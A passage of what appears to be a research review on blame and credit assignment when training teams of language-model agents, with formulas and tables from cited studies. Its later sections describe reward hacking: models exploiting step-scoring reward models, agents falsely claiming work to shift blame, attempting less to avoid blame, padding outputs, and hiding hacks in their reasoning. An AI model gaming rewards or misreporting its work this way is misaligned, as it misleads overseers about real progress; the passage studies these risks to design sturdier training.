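Suppose C3 samples four versions of the data engineer's step 3. Two save the labels, and the team succeeds in three of four continuations from each. The other two omit the labels, and every continuation fails. Each version with the labels gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and each version without them gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If nothing the modeller could write would save the run, its honest report gets zero.

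C3 can also use fewer tokens than ordinary training. To train a team of two, Chen, Sun and colleagues sampled two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan, which takes 10 messages instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs. In the setting where they compared token use, C3 trained on 120 million tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO, which uses a learned critic, and 214 million for MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same score for the run.

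Over five training runs per method, C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. These gaps are too large to be chance, but much of the gain may come from learning to finish within the 512-token limit on each message rather than from better reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, more than any of the trained teams did under the shorter limit. In a single training run per method under the longer limit, C3 reached 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed to 1.9%.

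A separate test supports running alternatives rather than predicting their value as COMA does. Chen, Sun and colleagues made a reference ranking of four alternative messages from the results of 16 continuations each. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such reference rankings. A critic trained on data from the same team reached only 0.29, although it needs no new runs once trained.

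The first message is harder to score in longer chains of agents. For each team, Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations of each alternative first message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a team of two, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It drops mainly because the choice of first message matters less in most of the longer chains. In the team of ten, the first agent only restates the problem.

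The computation required also grows with the length of the run and the number of messages, as Zhang notes. With four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, crediting every message in the ten-agent chain requires generating about 760 messages, as many as in 76 complete runs. Even then, the ranking of the first message is close to random. Chen, Sun and colleagues did not train a team with CCPO, so no experiment has yet compared training a team by replacing messages against training it by removing agents.

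## How much wrong blame can training tolerate?

Replaying a run with alternative messages shows what the original message contributed, but it takes many extra runs. An attributor that only reads the log needs far less compute but is often wrong. Its value for training depends on how often it errs and, even more, on where its errors occur.

Suppose a failed run has $n$ candidate steps and one of them is guilty. The attributor names that step with probability $p$ and otherwise picks an innocent step at random, so each innocent step takes the blame with probability $(1-p)/(n-1)$. On average, the guilty step's penalty exceeds an innocent step's by

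$$p - \frac{1-p}{n-1} = \frac{np-1}{n-1}.$$

| Step accuracy in a run of 20 steps | Extra penalty for the guilty step | Failures needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (guessing) | 0 | no number is enough |
| 14.2% (best in 2025) | 0.10 | about 76 |
| 57.6% (BLADE's average) | 0.55 | about 4 |

Both attributors give a training signal in the right direction, but the 2025 attributor's signal is weak. The last column gives the number of failures needed for the gap between the guilty step and one particular innocent step to reach two standard errors. This assumes that the same two steps appear in every failure. A real team makes mistakes in many different situations, so it would need more runs.

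An accuracy figure means little without the length of the run. An attributor with 14.2% accuracy does worse than random guessing in a five-step run, where a guess is right 20% of the time. In a very long run, a guess is almost never right, so the attributor's advantage over guessing is close to its full accuracy, $p$.

Even random blame does no harm on average, because it falls only on failed runs. Suppose the team always fails when the data engineer omits the labels, and fails 40% of the time when it saves them. Blaming one of 20 steps at random then penalises the omission in 5% of the runs where it occurs, and the correct save in 2% of the runs where it occurs. On average, random blame has the same effect as the shared penalty at a twentieth of its strength, but it adds noise.

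### Errors that lean one way

Real attributors make systematic errors. Suppose an attributor blames the last speaker in half of all failures and names the guilty step in the other half, so its accuracy is at least 50%. In the run with the missing labels, the modeller can end the run by reporting the problem, or it can pass a useless model to the analyst. The run fails either way. Reporting makes the modeller the last speaker and brings it an average penalty of 0.5, while passing on the useless model brings no penalty. Training therefore teaches the modeller to hide the problem, and adding more runs doesn't remove this bias but only makes the estimate of the average penalty more precise.

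The habit does this damage because the modeller can choose whether to speak last. If the analyst always speaks last, all of its actions carry the same extra penalty, so the penalty cancels out.

An attributor can also miss some mistakes more often than others. The one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found 52% of late decisive steps but only 8% of early ones. In a 20-step run where wrong blame is spread evenly over the other steps, the decisive step's chance of being blamed would exceed any other step's by 0.49 if it came late and by 0.03 if it came early. A planner, which acts early, would therefore get a signal about 16 times weaker than the agents that finish the task.

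The attributor's accuracy may also fall during training, because the team first unlearns the mistakes that the attributor is best at finding. Suppose two mistakes each cause half of the failures, and the attributor finds one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Its accuracy starts at 50% and falls to 10% once the team has stopped making the first mistake.

A developer could correct the last-speaker habit by subtracting the average blame for messages that end a run from every verdict on such a message. Fan and colleagues corrected their judge's low scores for purchases in the same way. The modeller would then get no extra blame for reporting the missing labels, but the correction would also remove any justified blame for giving up too early.

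### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how a verifier's errors affect GRPO. A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A right answer therefore earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

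$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the two kinds of answer differ by $J/\sigma$ in advantage. Let $b$ be the probability that the model answers wrongly and $\eta$ the learning rate. Training then changes $b$ at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors, accuracy on held-out tasks rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$.

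The gap in the blame formula is the same quantity if blame counts as the positive verdict, because the attributor's TPR is then $p$ and its FPR is $(1-p)/(n-1)$. But the theory covers whole answers rather than steps that depend on one another. It also assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, which isn't true of an attributor with the last-speaker habit.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can make it collapse. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Tolerance varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, a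 level at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

Errors in individual rewards do more damage than errors that reverse a whole group's rewards. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered it by at most 2. This is probably because eight failures still have equal rewards after all eight are reversed, so they produce no update. Reversing only one creates a false success with a normalised advantage of +2.65. An attributor's errors resemble these individual reversals. Attribution is most useful in groups where every run fails, but those groups have no true success to outweigh a wrong verdict.

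Errors that repeat the model's own mistakes are harmful even if the policy cannot exploit them. When researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. A team runs a similar risk if the same model plays the agents and attributes their failures. Polling several attributors may not help much, since one study found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

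A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by subtracting the rate at which innocent steps are blamed from each verdict, then dividing the result by $J$. This gives the right penalty on average. With the 2025 attributor, it would raise the penalty on a named step from 1 to about 9.9, even if the step was wrongly named. Gupta and Joshi point out that these corrections become noisy as $J$ shrinks. A related correction failed on errors that copied the model's own mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

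### Is there a minimum accuracy?

According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They take this result from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a judge can tell if a final answer matches a reference answer. Each of its 1,000 questions has one right and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50% and $J$ is twice the accuracy minus one.

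| Verdict | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of guessing (%) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer judges that made the policy worse | 81 or less | 50 | 0.62 or less |
| Answer judges that improved it | 92 or more | 50 | 0.84 or more |
| Best attributor of 2025, 20 steps | 14.2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| BLADE, 20 steps | 57.6 | 5 | 0.55 |

The result doesn't fit the theory of random errors, which predicts slower learning at $J = 0.62$, not decline. Probably the judges' errors were not random, or they became more frequent on the answers the policy produced in training. A judge can be much less reliable on some answers than it is on average. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 answers on which strong models disagreed. Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 81.1% on the ordinary answers, scored 51.5% on these, and Qwen3-4B fell from 92.0% to 72.4%. Rejecting every answer in this harder set would score 70.9%.

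The answer judges' percentages can't be applied directly to step verdicts, because an answer judge chooses between yes and no with the correct answer in front of it, while an attributor picks one step out of many. If each run is counted as 20 yes-or-no answers, even the 2025 attributor is right 91% of the time, but an attributor that never blamed any step would be right 95% of the time. Comparing $J$ is fairer, and BLADE's $J$ falls within the range of the answer judges that made the policy worse.

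However, an answer judge supplies the whole reward, so its errors decide what counts as success. A developer can instead add blame, with a small weight, to a final score from a reliable checker. The final score still favours runs that succeed, but it can't correct the modeller that learned to hide the missing labels, because both of the modeller's options led to failure.

A more accurate attributor may also improve training less than expected. In one study in the review, replacing the standard answer checker with a far more accurate one raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

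### Is false blame worse than a missed mistake?

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that undeserved credit does more harm than missed credit. They found that process reward models often approve plausible but wrong steps. One model recognised 95% of the correct steps in a benchmark but only 31% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.26. They attribute this bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled solutions, 73% of the steps are correct, but only 14% of the solutions are correct.

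Their proof concerns choosing among finished answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and a scorer accepts all of these but also 69% of the wrong ones. A choice among the accepted answers is then right only $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.69) \approx 27\%$ of the time, however many answers the model produces. If the scorer instead rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the chance of getting a right answer approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

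PRISM trains the scorer to rank pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that could follow the same partial solution. To get more pairs, it uses later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations, since they would come too early at that point. This lowered the scorer's approval rate for wrong steps from 69.3% to 47.1%.

The proof doesn't cover weight updates. For those, Agrawal and colleagues use the formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It multiplies a step's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the step's score, so an overrated step can become much too likely. But the change in the ratio between two steps' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so underrating the right step by 0.5 does as much harm as overrating the wrong one by 0.5.

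Experiments give some support to the claim that undeserved credit does more harm than wrong blame. In Python tests by Rad and colleagues, training without verifier errors reached 20.8%. At $J = 0.3$, it reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6% when most were approvals of wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which may explain the gap. Suppose 90% of answers are wrong. If a verifier accepts 30% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, $\sigma$ is 0.17, and the average advantage of right answers is 1.8 higher than that of wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones has the same $J$, but $\sigma$ is 0.44 and the difference is only 0.7. If only 10% of answers are wrong, the two results swap. If this explanation is right, undeserved credit is the worse error mainly on tasks that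 the model usually fails.

The balance between the two errors is different for blame. When an attributor that must name one step names the wrong one, it makes both errors at once, because it misses the step that caused the failure and penalizes one that didn't. With 20 steps and a penalty of −1, subtracting the average penalty gives the blamed step −0.95 and every other step +0.05. The missed step therefore gets almost no undeserved credit, while the wrongly blamed step gets a strong push in the wrong direction.

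That is a reason to let the attributor abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose it names a step in only 40% of failures and is right in 80% of those cases. Out of 100 failures, it names the wrong step in 8 and the responsible step in 32. An attributor that always answers and is right 57.6% of the time names the wrong step in 42 and the responsible step in 58. If the abstaining attributor's errors are spread evenly, detecting the difference takes about nine failures instead of four, so abstaining slows learning. Abstaining helps when the uncertain verdicts are the biased ones.

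Labels from replay err in both directions as well. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked labels for mathematics solutions that count a step as correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the right answer. These labels agreed with human ones in only 61% to 67% of cases, depending on which model wrote the continuations. They can mark a wrong step as correct because the model later fixes the error, or a correct step as wrong because every continuation makes a later mistake. When the researchers used a language model to discard successes that depended on a later correction, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

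For training, not all of this disagreement is error, because the advantage of a step does depend on whether later steps repair it.

### What experiments with teams show

The closest evidence from teams comes from rewriting prompts. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) traces an error in a team's output backwards by calculating how strongly each earlier message influenced the wording of the next. GPT-4 then uses these trails to rewrite the agents' prompts. *GBC* compares four formulas for influence on 100 dialogues about booking hotels, trains and similar services. It counts an attribution as accurate if the trail includes the agents responsible for the dialogue's topics.

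| Influence formula | Attribution accuracy | Requests completed, Qwen3-32B (%) | Requests completed, Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | – | 80 | 57 |
| Average size of the gradient | Higher | 94 | 7 |
| Largest size of the gradient | Higher | 95 | 54 |
| Average of gradient times input | Lower | 83 | 59 |
| Largest gradient times input | Lower | 86 | 62 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that more accurate attribution goes with larger gains. That holds for Qwen, but the order is reversed with Llama, and one of the more accurate formulas left the team almost unable to complete a request. Four formulas are too few to establish a link. The measure of accuracy is also loose, because a trail can include the right agent without identifying its mistake.

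We found no study that varies an attributor's error rate while training a team's weights. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, likewise report that nobody has studied verifier errors in agent training. The experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could inject known errors into a team's runs, replace a chosen share of the correct verdicts with random ones or with verdicts that blame the last speaker, and compare the trained teams.

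A less noisy reward appears to help teams learn. Ben-Gal (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, shows that under a shared reward, each agent's update includes noise from all the other agents. A training experiment with nine agents, planned in advance, tested a contribution signal that subtracts a baseline from the shared reward, as CCPO does. Agents learned faster with this signal than with the shared reward alone, and training tolerated twice the learning rate. Ben-Gal also proves that rewarding only the agent whose answer the system selects is biased, because an agent can then gain by taking reward from its competitors. As with the last-speaker habit, more runs would not remove that bias.

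### Using the judge only on successful runs

One way to avoid false blame is not to blame steps at all. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, train a single agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In their method, CW-GRPO, a judge marks each search round as useful if it found new relevant evidence and the agent reasoned correctly. In a successful run, the advantage of round $t$ is

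$$A_t = A\,c_t\,(T-1),$$

where $A$ is the run's ordinary advantage, $T-1$ is the number of search rounds, and the weights $c_t$ divide the credit equally among the useful rounds. If a run with an advantage of +0.75 has three rounds and one was useless, the useful rounds get +1.125 each and the useless one gets 0. In a failed run, every round gets the same penalty.

Wang and colleagues treat failures differently, since many sensible searches fail only because the collection lacks the answer. A judge required to blame a step in such a search would blame a good decision. They expect step-level blame to work better in mathematics, where an error is often in a particular line.

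Compared with plain GRPO, CW-GRPO raised accuracy from 29.9% to 31.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.0% to 22.3% with a smaller one. The test has 400 questions, so these gains amount to about five or six questions. With the larger model, accuracy was 29.2% when the judge checked only the reasoning and 28.6% when it checked only the evidence. Both are slightly below plain GRPO, which suggests that a less careful judge can be worse than none, though differences this small could be due to chance.

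A wrong verdict in CW-GRPO can give a step undeserved credit but can't single out a step for a failure it didn't cause. However, the method lacks the main advantage of assigning blame, because it provides no extra training signal when every run in a group fails.

### Testing a suspicion before using it

A developer can also use the judge only to choose which turns to test. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROVER, a method that does this for single agents. A judge compares a successful run with failed runs of the same task and proposes a passage of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The program then restores the states before and after the passage and lets the agent continue eight times from each. If the agent succeeds more often from the state after the passage, the passage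 receives the difference in success rate as extra credit.

A wrong proposal mostly wastes computation rather than training the agent incorrectly. It can still do some harm, because PROVER discards negative differences in success rate but keeps positive ones. If a passage changes nothing and the agent succeeds half the time from the points before and after it, chance alone gives the passage an average bonus of about 0.10.

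| Training method | Average success, 2B model (%) | Average success, 4B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with the same number of extra runs | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Judge's labels used directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Random passage, tested | – | 59.7 |
| Judge's passage, tested | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The averages cover household tasks, shopping and question answering. Testing the judge's proposals worked better than trusting its labels, and testing random passages gave no gain over GRPO, so both the judge and the test matter. On question answering, 62.5% of the judge's passages passed the test, compared with 19.5% of random ones. The strongest judge that Jung and colleagues tried did not produce the best agent, but they seem to have trained each version only once, so the ranking of judges is uncertain.

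PROVER examines successful runs and skips groups in which every run failed. A version that assigns blame would restore a failed run to the points before and after the suspected step and continue it from each. If the chance of success fell from 60% to 10%, the step would receive a penalty of 0.5, which estimates its advantage instead of only marking it wrong. This would work even if all eight runs in the group had failed, as long as some continuations from before the step succeeded.

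The attributor's accuracy would then mainly determine how much compute testing takes. With 16 continuations per flagged step, finding one step that caused a failure takes about 113 continuations on average at 14.2% accuracy and 28 at 57.6%. However, the program tests only the steps the attributor flags, so if the attributor never flags the planner's steps, testing won't find the planner's mistakes.

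### Naming several suspects

An attributor can also return a set of steps that contains the guilty one with a chosen probability. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any scorer. For each failed run with a known guilty step, they calculate how high the threshold must be for the set to include that step. With 99 such runs and a target of 80%, they would use the 80th smallest threshold. The set this threshold produces for a new failure contains the guilty step at least 80% of the time.

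The guarantee holds even for a poor scorer, but the sets are then large. On Who&When, the best method that returns an unbroken stretch of steps ruled out only 31% of a run, which leaves about 14 steps in a 20-step run. If every step in the set received the full penalty, the step that caused the failure would be penalized in 80% of failures, and a step that didn't would be penalized in about 68%. That gap of 12 percentage points is barely larger than the 10-point gap from penalizing a single step chosen with 14.2% accuracy. With a scorer trained on injected errors, the sets were much smaller on similar runs, and in one case excluded 82% of the steps.

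Feng and colleagues use the sets to decide how far back to restart a failed run, not to train agents. In training, the program could use a set to choose which steps to test by replay, and could assign no blame when the set is very large. But the guarantee requires new failures to resemble the labelled ones. On Who&When, the best method simply keeps the beginning of each run, where most of the labelled errors fall. Training changes which mistakes a team makes and when it makes them, so the developer would have to label new failures and recalculate the threshold as the team improves.

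## Can agents learn to game the attributor?

Random errors by an attributor mostly slow training down. But if an agent can trigger an error by acting in a particular way, and the error raises its reward, training makes that behaviour more common. This is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the work doesn't improve. It can happen without any planning by the agent, as long as the behaviour occurs now and then for the updates to reinforce.

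### A possible case in a trained team

The closest observed case in a trained team comes from MAPPA, whose coach scores every action of every agent. Li and colleagues found that their data-science team first improved on both classification contests (predicting a category) and regression contests (predicting a number), then got worse at classification while keeping its gains on regression. On average, the coach gave every agent higher scores on regression.

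| | Start | After 11 passes through the data | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification successes, out of 16 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression successes, out of 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Data engineer's extra score on regression | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Modeller's extra score | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Analyst's extra score | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

Li and colleagues hypothesise that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression. The data engineer's results fit this hypothesis best. Its gap kept growing, and in the second half of training its average score rose from 5.09 to 5.60 out of 10 while the team's success rate fell.

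The evidence is thin, though. Classification success fell from 56.2% to 43.8%, a difference of only two runs out of 16, with a standard error of about 18 points. Li and colleagues picked the middle checkpoint because it had the highest overall success rate, so later checkpoints would tend to look worse even if nothing had changed. The data engineer's gap had already grown in the first half of training, when classification was improving, and the analyst's gap shrank throughout. Part of the growing gap may be deserved, because the team's regression predictions kept getting more accurate.

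It is also unclear how the preference would cause the drift. The team can't choose its contests, so a flat bonus for every action on regression contests would add noise without favouring one action over another. The agents could exploit the coach only if it rewarded particular habits that suit regression and failed to penalise them when they hurt results in a classification contest. The average scores don't show whether this happened.

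A developer could test the hypothesis by subtracting the coach's average score for each kind of contest and training the team again. If classification still declined, the preference would not be the cause. Li and colleagues suggest giving the coach its own past scores so that it can detect such imbalances, but haven't tried it. They found the drift because they tracked success separately for each kind of contest. It would not have been visible in the overall success rate, which was still higher at the end (58.3%) than at the start (50.0%).

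### What single agents learned from step scores

The evidence from single agents is much stronger. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models that read a mathematical solution, judge each step and then give a verdict on the whole. It then used these reward models instead of the correct answers to train a 7-billion-parameter model. With a well-designed reward, the trained model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on the correct answers. Less carefully designed rewards led to three exploits.

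| Reward | What the model learned to do | Why it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole response | Add an unrelated problem that it could already solve | The reward model judged the added problem |
| Verdict (60%) plus the share of correct steps (40%) | Split simple arithmetic into many steps | Easy steps raised the share |
| Each correct step earns 1 divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step | A single step earned the full 1 |

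The first exploit was the most destructive. When reward models that judge steps were used, training rewards became perfect within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit with a fixed rule outside the reward model, under which a response gets no reward unless it contains exactly one final answer and no text after it.

The second exploit needed only a small incentive. The model used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 steps later. If one step is wrong, the extra steps raise the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But GRPO can turn such a small difference into a large advantage when all the attempts get the same verdict. The reward model also missed more errors in long solutions.

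*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested how easily existing process reward models can be fooled. Rewording a solution should not change its score, and it barely did. But inserting an unfounded assumption, which lowered the average score by 0.78 with the Qwen model, lowered it by only 0.15 with Skywork. Removing the question lowered Qwen's score by just 0.07, so its scores depended little on the problem the steps were supposed to solve.

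They then trained a small policy on competition problems with one of these models as its only reward. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of the gain came from style. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, which left it little room to improve its accuracy, and an easier set might have produced less hacking.

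With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Qwen checks for the first wrong step, and that sentence contains none. In an earlier test, Tiwari and colleagues had searched for strings of text that raise the score of a flawed solution. The strings raised the smaller Skywork model's score from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems but didn't work on Qwen. A developer therefore can't rely on that kind of test alone, because a model that passes it can still be exploited in training.

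An attributor that looks for the decisive error is closer to Qwen than to Skywork, because it too searches for something wrong.

### Which loophole will training find first?

A judge can have many weaknesses that never matter because the policy never stumbles on them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict which one a policy will exploit first. For each type of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct, they multiply two rates:

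$$\text{exposure} = \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is how often the policy produces that type of answer before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If 4% of responses are of one type and the judge accepts 60% of them, a training step with 256 responses rewards that type about six times.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges in 36 main runs. They fine-tuned the model to produce 14 types of empty answer at chosen rates. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In six further runs, they chose pairs of types for which exposure disagreed with either the production rate or the acceptance rate, and exposure correctly predicted which type the model would exploit first in all six.

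Policies sometimes exploited a more accurate judge more often. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its base model was less accurate (93.3%) but accepted the empty answers less often, and a policy exploited it in one run out of three.

Exploitation occurred only on problems the policy rarely solved. There, an accepted empty answer is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Failure attribution is most useful on hard tasks like these, where an action that tricks the attributor would be rewarded alongside few real successes.

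The experiments needed artificial help because the original model almost never produced these empty answers (19 times in 174,760 responses) and never learned to exploit them. Agents may already produce other behaviours that could fool an attributor, and do so more often than this. For example, false claims about tests were the most common recurring error in Tian and colleagues' command-line agent. A developer could list such behaviours and measure how often the untrained team shows each one and how often the attributor fails to mark it as a fault. Multiplying the two rates would show which loopholes to fix first. This method hasn't been tried on an attributor.

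One round of fixes wouldn't be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploited type and repeated two of the runs, another type took over, delayed by only 10 updates in one run and 20 in the other. Even without a fix, a type that the judge accepted more often sometimes overtook the first one. The developer would therefore have to measure again during training and update the attributor as the team's behaviour changes.

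### Shifting blame in the log

Agents in a team can game an attributor in ways a single agent can't, because the attributor compares agents and reads what they write about their work. The exploits in this and the next two parts follow from how the rewards work, but no study has yet shown a trained team using them.

Suppose the data engineer fails to save the labels but ends its turn by saying it saved all three files. The modeller then reports that the labels are missing. An attributor that reads only the messages can't tell which agent is right, and may conclude that the modeller looked in the wrong place. If the false claim shifts the blame in half of these failures, it halves the data engineer's average penalty. Training would then reinforce making the false claim along with, or even instead of, saving the labels.

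Giving each agent its own penalty creates an incentive to game the attributor. Under a shared reward, the data engineer gains nothing by shifting blame to the modeller, because both lose equally. As a safeguard, Li and colleagues propose requiring the credit and blame for all steps to add up to the final result. This would stop agents from collecting credit with unnecessary steps, but they could still shift blame to one another, because doing so doesn't change the total.

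The best protection is evidence that the agents can't write. For example, the file list that MAPPA's coach receives would show that the data engineer's statement is false. Replay also helps, because if saving the labels at step 3 raises the success rate and correcting the modeller's step doesn't, the wording of the log makes no difference to the verdict. These replays need a checker that the agents can't manipulate, or a hack will look like a successful repair.

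An attributor also can't count on agents to describe their own misconduct. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on programming tasks with an exploitable test program, and all four learned to trick it into reporting success. In their reasoning, two of the models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of theirs, although the training never rewarded concealment.

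### Doing less to avoid blame

An agent can also avoid blame by attempting less. Suppose the modeller could try to rebuild the missing labels, and the attempt would save the run with probability $q$. If the attempt fails, the attributor blames it half the time. If the modeller only reports the missing file, it gets no blame. With a success worth 1 and blame weighted by $w$, the expected rewards are

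$$\text{attempt: } q - \tfrac{1}{2}w(1-q), \qquad \text{report only: } 0.$$

At $w = 1$, the attempt raises the modeller's expected reward only if it works more than a third of the time. A modeller that could rescue one run in five would learn not to try, and the team would lose those runs. At $w = 0.1$, the threshold drops to about 5%. If the team trains on blame alone, an attempt raises the expected reward only if it is certain to work. Putting a small weight on blame and a large one on the verified result therefore removes most of this problem. The policy that wrote one harmless sentence and stopped had no verified result in its reward to keep it working on the task.

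MAPPA's scoring scale discourages inaction by giving 0 or 1 for producing nothing useful and 4 or 5 for a real attempt whose code fails. FlowRight's blame term has no such safeguard. The Inventor is blamed only for parts of the workflow that use something it created, so an Inventor that creates nothing can't be blamed. Guo and colleagues found that letting the team create new tools and agents raised accuracy by 4.8 points, more than any other design choice they tested.

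The reward for a correct answer should usually keep the Inventor working. Suppose a new component raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 points. With a weight of 0.6 on the answer, this adds 0.03 to the expected reward. If the component is the Inventor's only one and it fails, the penalty is 0.1. Inventing therefore increases the expected reward overall as long as the component fails less than 30% of the time.

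Replay can miss inaction once the agents have learned it. If the modeller has stopped making rescue attempts, resampling its step never produces one, so the developer would have to insert an attempt from an earlier version of the modeller or from another model. A simpler warning sign is that actions or tool calls per agent fall along with blame. Li and colleagues recommend tracking such behaviour alongside the scores for this reason.

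### Diluting blame and claiming credit

FlowRight's penalty is the share of a role's components at fault, so one faulty component out of four gives a penalty of 0.25, while one out of ten gives 0.10. A role with four components can therefore reduce its penalty by adding six that do nothing useful but never fail. Adding components that fail as often as the others wouldn't help, because the expected share at fault would stay the same.

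None of the other four terms in FlowRight's reward explicitly penalizes size, so harmless components could be added without penalty unless the validity check rejects components that serve no purpose. The main protection is the low weight on blame. At 0.1, the six extra components reduce the blame penalty by only 0.015. A correct answer adds 0.6 to 0.8 to the reward, so the extra components lower the expected reward if they make a correct answer even 2 or 3 percentage points less likely.

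This protection disappears when every workflow in a group gives a wrong answer. GRPO's normalisation then turns even a difference of 0.015 into a full-sized advantage for the padded workflows. Guo and colleagues report no padding, but the model in *ScalePRM* that doubled its number of steps responded to a very similar incentive.

A fixed penalty for each faulty component would end the dilution, but it would also encourage building as little as possible, since every added component could fail. *ScalePRM* found the same two exploits, with one reward leading to too many steps and another to a single step. Replay avoids both problems by setting the penalty equal to the fall in the team's chance of success that the fault causes, regardless of how many harmless components surround it. A developer without the budget for replays could at least monitor the average size of the workflows.

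SEPO, in which two agents score themselves and each other, has a different weakness. Since an agent's weight scales both its credit and its blame, raising the weight by $\delta$ when the team succeeds with probability $p$ changes the agent's expected reward by about

$$0.2\,\delta\,p - 0.2\,\delta\,(1-p) = 0.2\,\delta\,(2p-1).$$

An agent therefore gains by claiming more credit when the team's expected success rate is above 50%, and by claiming less when it is below 50%, regardless of who did the work. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 gains the agent 0.024 at a success rate of 80% and loses it 0.016 at 30%. Subtracting the agent's average weight removes the constant bonus for always claiming a lot of credit, but an attempt with a higher claim than the others still does better when it succeeds. This assumes that training also updates the messages that contain the scores.

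Li, Tian and colleagues cap these adjustments, which limits the damage unless every attempt fails. In that case, each agent gains by scoring itself low and its partner high, which is another way to shift blame.

Using more agents as judges might not help if training also updates the judges. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 solutions. For 150 updates, this worked about as well as rewarding it for matching the correct answers, but performance then collapsed as the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Agents that vote on which agent was at fault could likewise learn to agree on a convenient one to blame.

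### When one agent's hack spreads to others

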